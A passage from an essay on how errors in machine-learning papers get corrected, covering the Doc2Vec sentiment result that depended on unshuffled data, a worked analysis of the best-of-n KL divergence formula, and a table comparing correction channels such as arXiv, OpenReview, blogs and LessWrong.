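A criticism may have little effect even when it comes from one of the paper's authors, as with Doc2Vec. Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov published the method at ICML in 2014. It represents each document as a list of numbers, which it adjusts to help a model predict the document's words, so documents with similar content should end up with similar lists. Le and Mikolov reported excellent results at classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

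Mikolov then worked with Grégoire Mesnil, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Yoshua Bengio on *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014). They followed Le's advice on the settings and matched the original accuracy of 92.6%, but only when they left the training and test data unshuffled, so they considered the result invalid. If a file lists all the positive reviews before the negative ones, a model that keeps changing as it reads may pick up a review's position in the file, which reveals whether the review is positive.

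That explanation appeared in a footnote to a paper about something else. Many of Doc2Vec's nearly 14,000 citations are probably there to credit the idea or the software, neither of which depends on the disputed 92.6%, so we can't tell from the count how many researchers believed the result.

Even an author who wants to correct the record may need a co-author's agreement. PMLR's rules don't cover disagreements between co-authors about a result. TMLR's process at least partly does. When one author asks for a retraction, the editors-in-chief contact every author and then decide whether to retract the paper.

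### The best-of-n formula

OpenAI's summarisation paper gives a formula for the KL divergence between the answers that best-of-n sampling keeps and the model's original ones. The error here is subtler, because the formula is correct under an assumption that often nearly holds.

Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer, so an answer at u = 0.9 beats 90% of them. The system keeps an answer only if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n answers could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer by

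n × uⁿ⁻¹

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that win:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u among winners)

If no two answers ever tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 before selection. The average of log u among winners is then −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 2 this is 0.193. But a language model can write the same answer twice, and then two answers do tie. Suppose it has only two possible answers and writes each half the time. With best-of-2, the better answer wins unless the model writes the worse one twice, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. The true divergence is

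0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131

With four equally likely answers, it is 0.174. The more varied the answers are, the closer the true value gets to 0.193.

The formula never underestimates the divergence. If we attach a random number to every answer and use it to break ties, the formula is exact for the pairs of answers and numbers. Ignoring the random numbers merges pairs that have the same answer, and merging outcomes never increases the divergence between two distributions.

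The error can be large when n is large. If the best possible answer has a 10% probability, selection can at most produce that answer every time, which gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. With n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91. But a model that writes long, varied summaries will almost never repeat itself, so the formula is nearly exact. Schaeffer and colleagues call the formula a loose upper bound, a description that fits short or repetitive answers better than long ones.

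Researchers used the formula to study what happens when a system is optimized too hard for a score. They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning by how much each method improved the answers at a given KL divergence. If the formula overstates the divergence for best-of-n, the method looks less efficient than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues cite four later papers in connection with the formula, including two by OpenAI researchers on over-optimization.

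Readers of the 2020 paper are unlikely to come across the correction. Beirami and colleagues published it in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. That title doesn't mention summarisation or an error, so someone searching for the original title would have no reason to click on it.

### The channels compared

The table below covers the seven channels. Its delays come from individual cases or from the earlier estimates, so they are only a rough guide to what a critic should expect.

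| Channel | What it tends to catch | Delay | Cost to the critic | Who judges | Attached to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference review | Contradictions and short mistakes in the text | None, because it comes before publication | Days of unpaid work, usually anonymous | Area chair | Only if the venue publishes reviews |
| OpenReview comments | Missing credit, in Schaeffer's and Kirsch's comments | Can appear during review | Little work, but the critic's name is public | Area chair before the decision, nobody afterwards | Yes, but only on OpenReview |
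| arXiv | Errors that authors admit, and some found by outsiders | 3 days for the first reply to Apple's paper | Small for authors, a written paper for outsiders | Nobody | Authors' new versions are, outsiders' replies are not |
| Comment-and-reply papers | Unfair comparisons and disputed interpretations | 3 months at Distill | Correspondence and often review, for little credit | Editors, often with reviewers | Yes |
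| Critique papers | Mismatched baselines, weak statistics and faulty proofs | About 8 months on average for a conference to publish a finished critique | Often months of work and computing | Reviewers and an area chair or editor | No |
| Blogs and social media | Bad baselines, disputed priority and vague claims | 5 to 13 months in three dated cases | Often little work, but possible public attacks | Nobody | No |
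| Alignment Forum and LessWrong | Faulty proofs and overstated results | 8 weeks for the resampling theorem | Sometimes days of work | Nobody, though readers vote | Yes, for comments under a post |

TMLR is faster than the conferences for critique papers. According to its FAQ, it aims to decide within about nine weeks of submission, well under the earlier estimate of 101 days.

Criticism published through fast channels tends to be hard to find from the original paper, because only those who control the paper's page can add anything to it. A blogger can publish in an hour because nobody else has to agree, but a critic who wants a notice on a *Nature* paper has to persuade the editors, who will want to hear from the authors and perhaps from reviewers. *Nature* took 27 months to add its note to the AlphaChip paper. Much of that time went on the outside tests that gave the editors a reason to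 act.

Waiting for a judgement on a criticism doesn't guarantee that the original paper will be marked. Writing a critique paper is the slowest option for many critics, and even then the original doesn't change unless its publisher adds a link to the critique.

The exceptions are fast because the person making the correction can already edit the page or comment on it. Authors can replace their own arXiv papers, and OpenAI could withdraw its mathematics manuscripts within a day. Any LessWrong user can comment under a post, which is where Gillen and Harwood put their counterexample. ICLR lets outsiders comment on submissions for a few weeks each year.

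A drawback of open access is that readers see criticism before anyone has checked it. The user who named reviewers on 600 ICLR papers exploited the same openness that Schaeffer and Kirsch used. A publisher could reduce this risk by linking to criticism that appears elsewhere and labeling whether anyone has reviewed it. That would require much less of an editor than deciding who is right.

arXiv is in a good position to try this. It already requires anyone who posts a comment on another paper to give that paper's arXiv number, so it could use those numbers to list the comments on the original's page automatically. Carlini and colleagues' refutation might not count, because arXiv's rule covers short comments and theirs is closer to a full paper. But arXiv could let authors of longer critiques opt in by giving the number in the same way.
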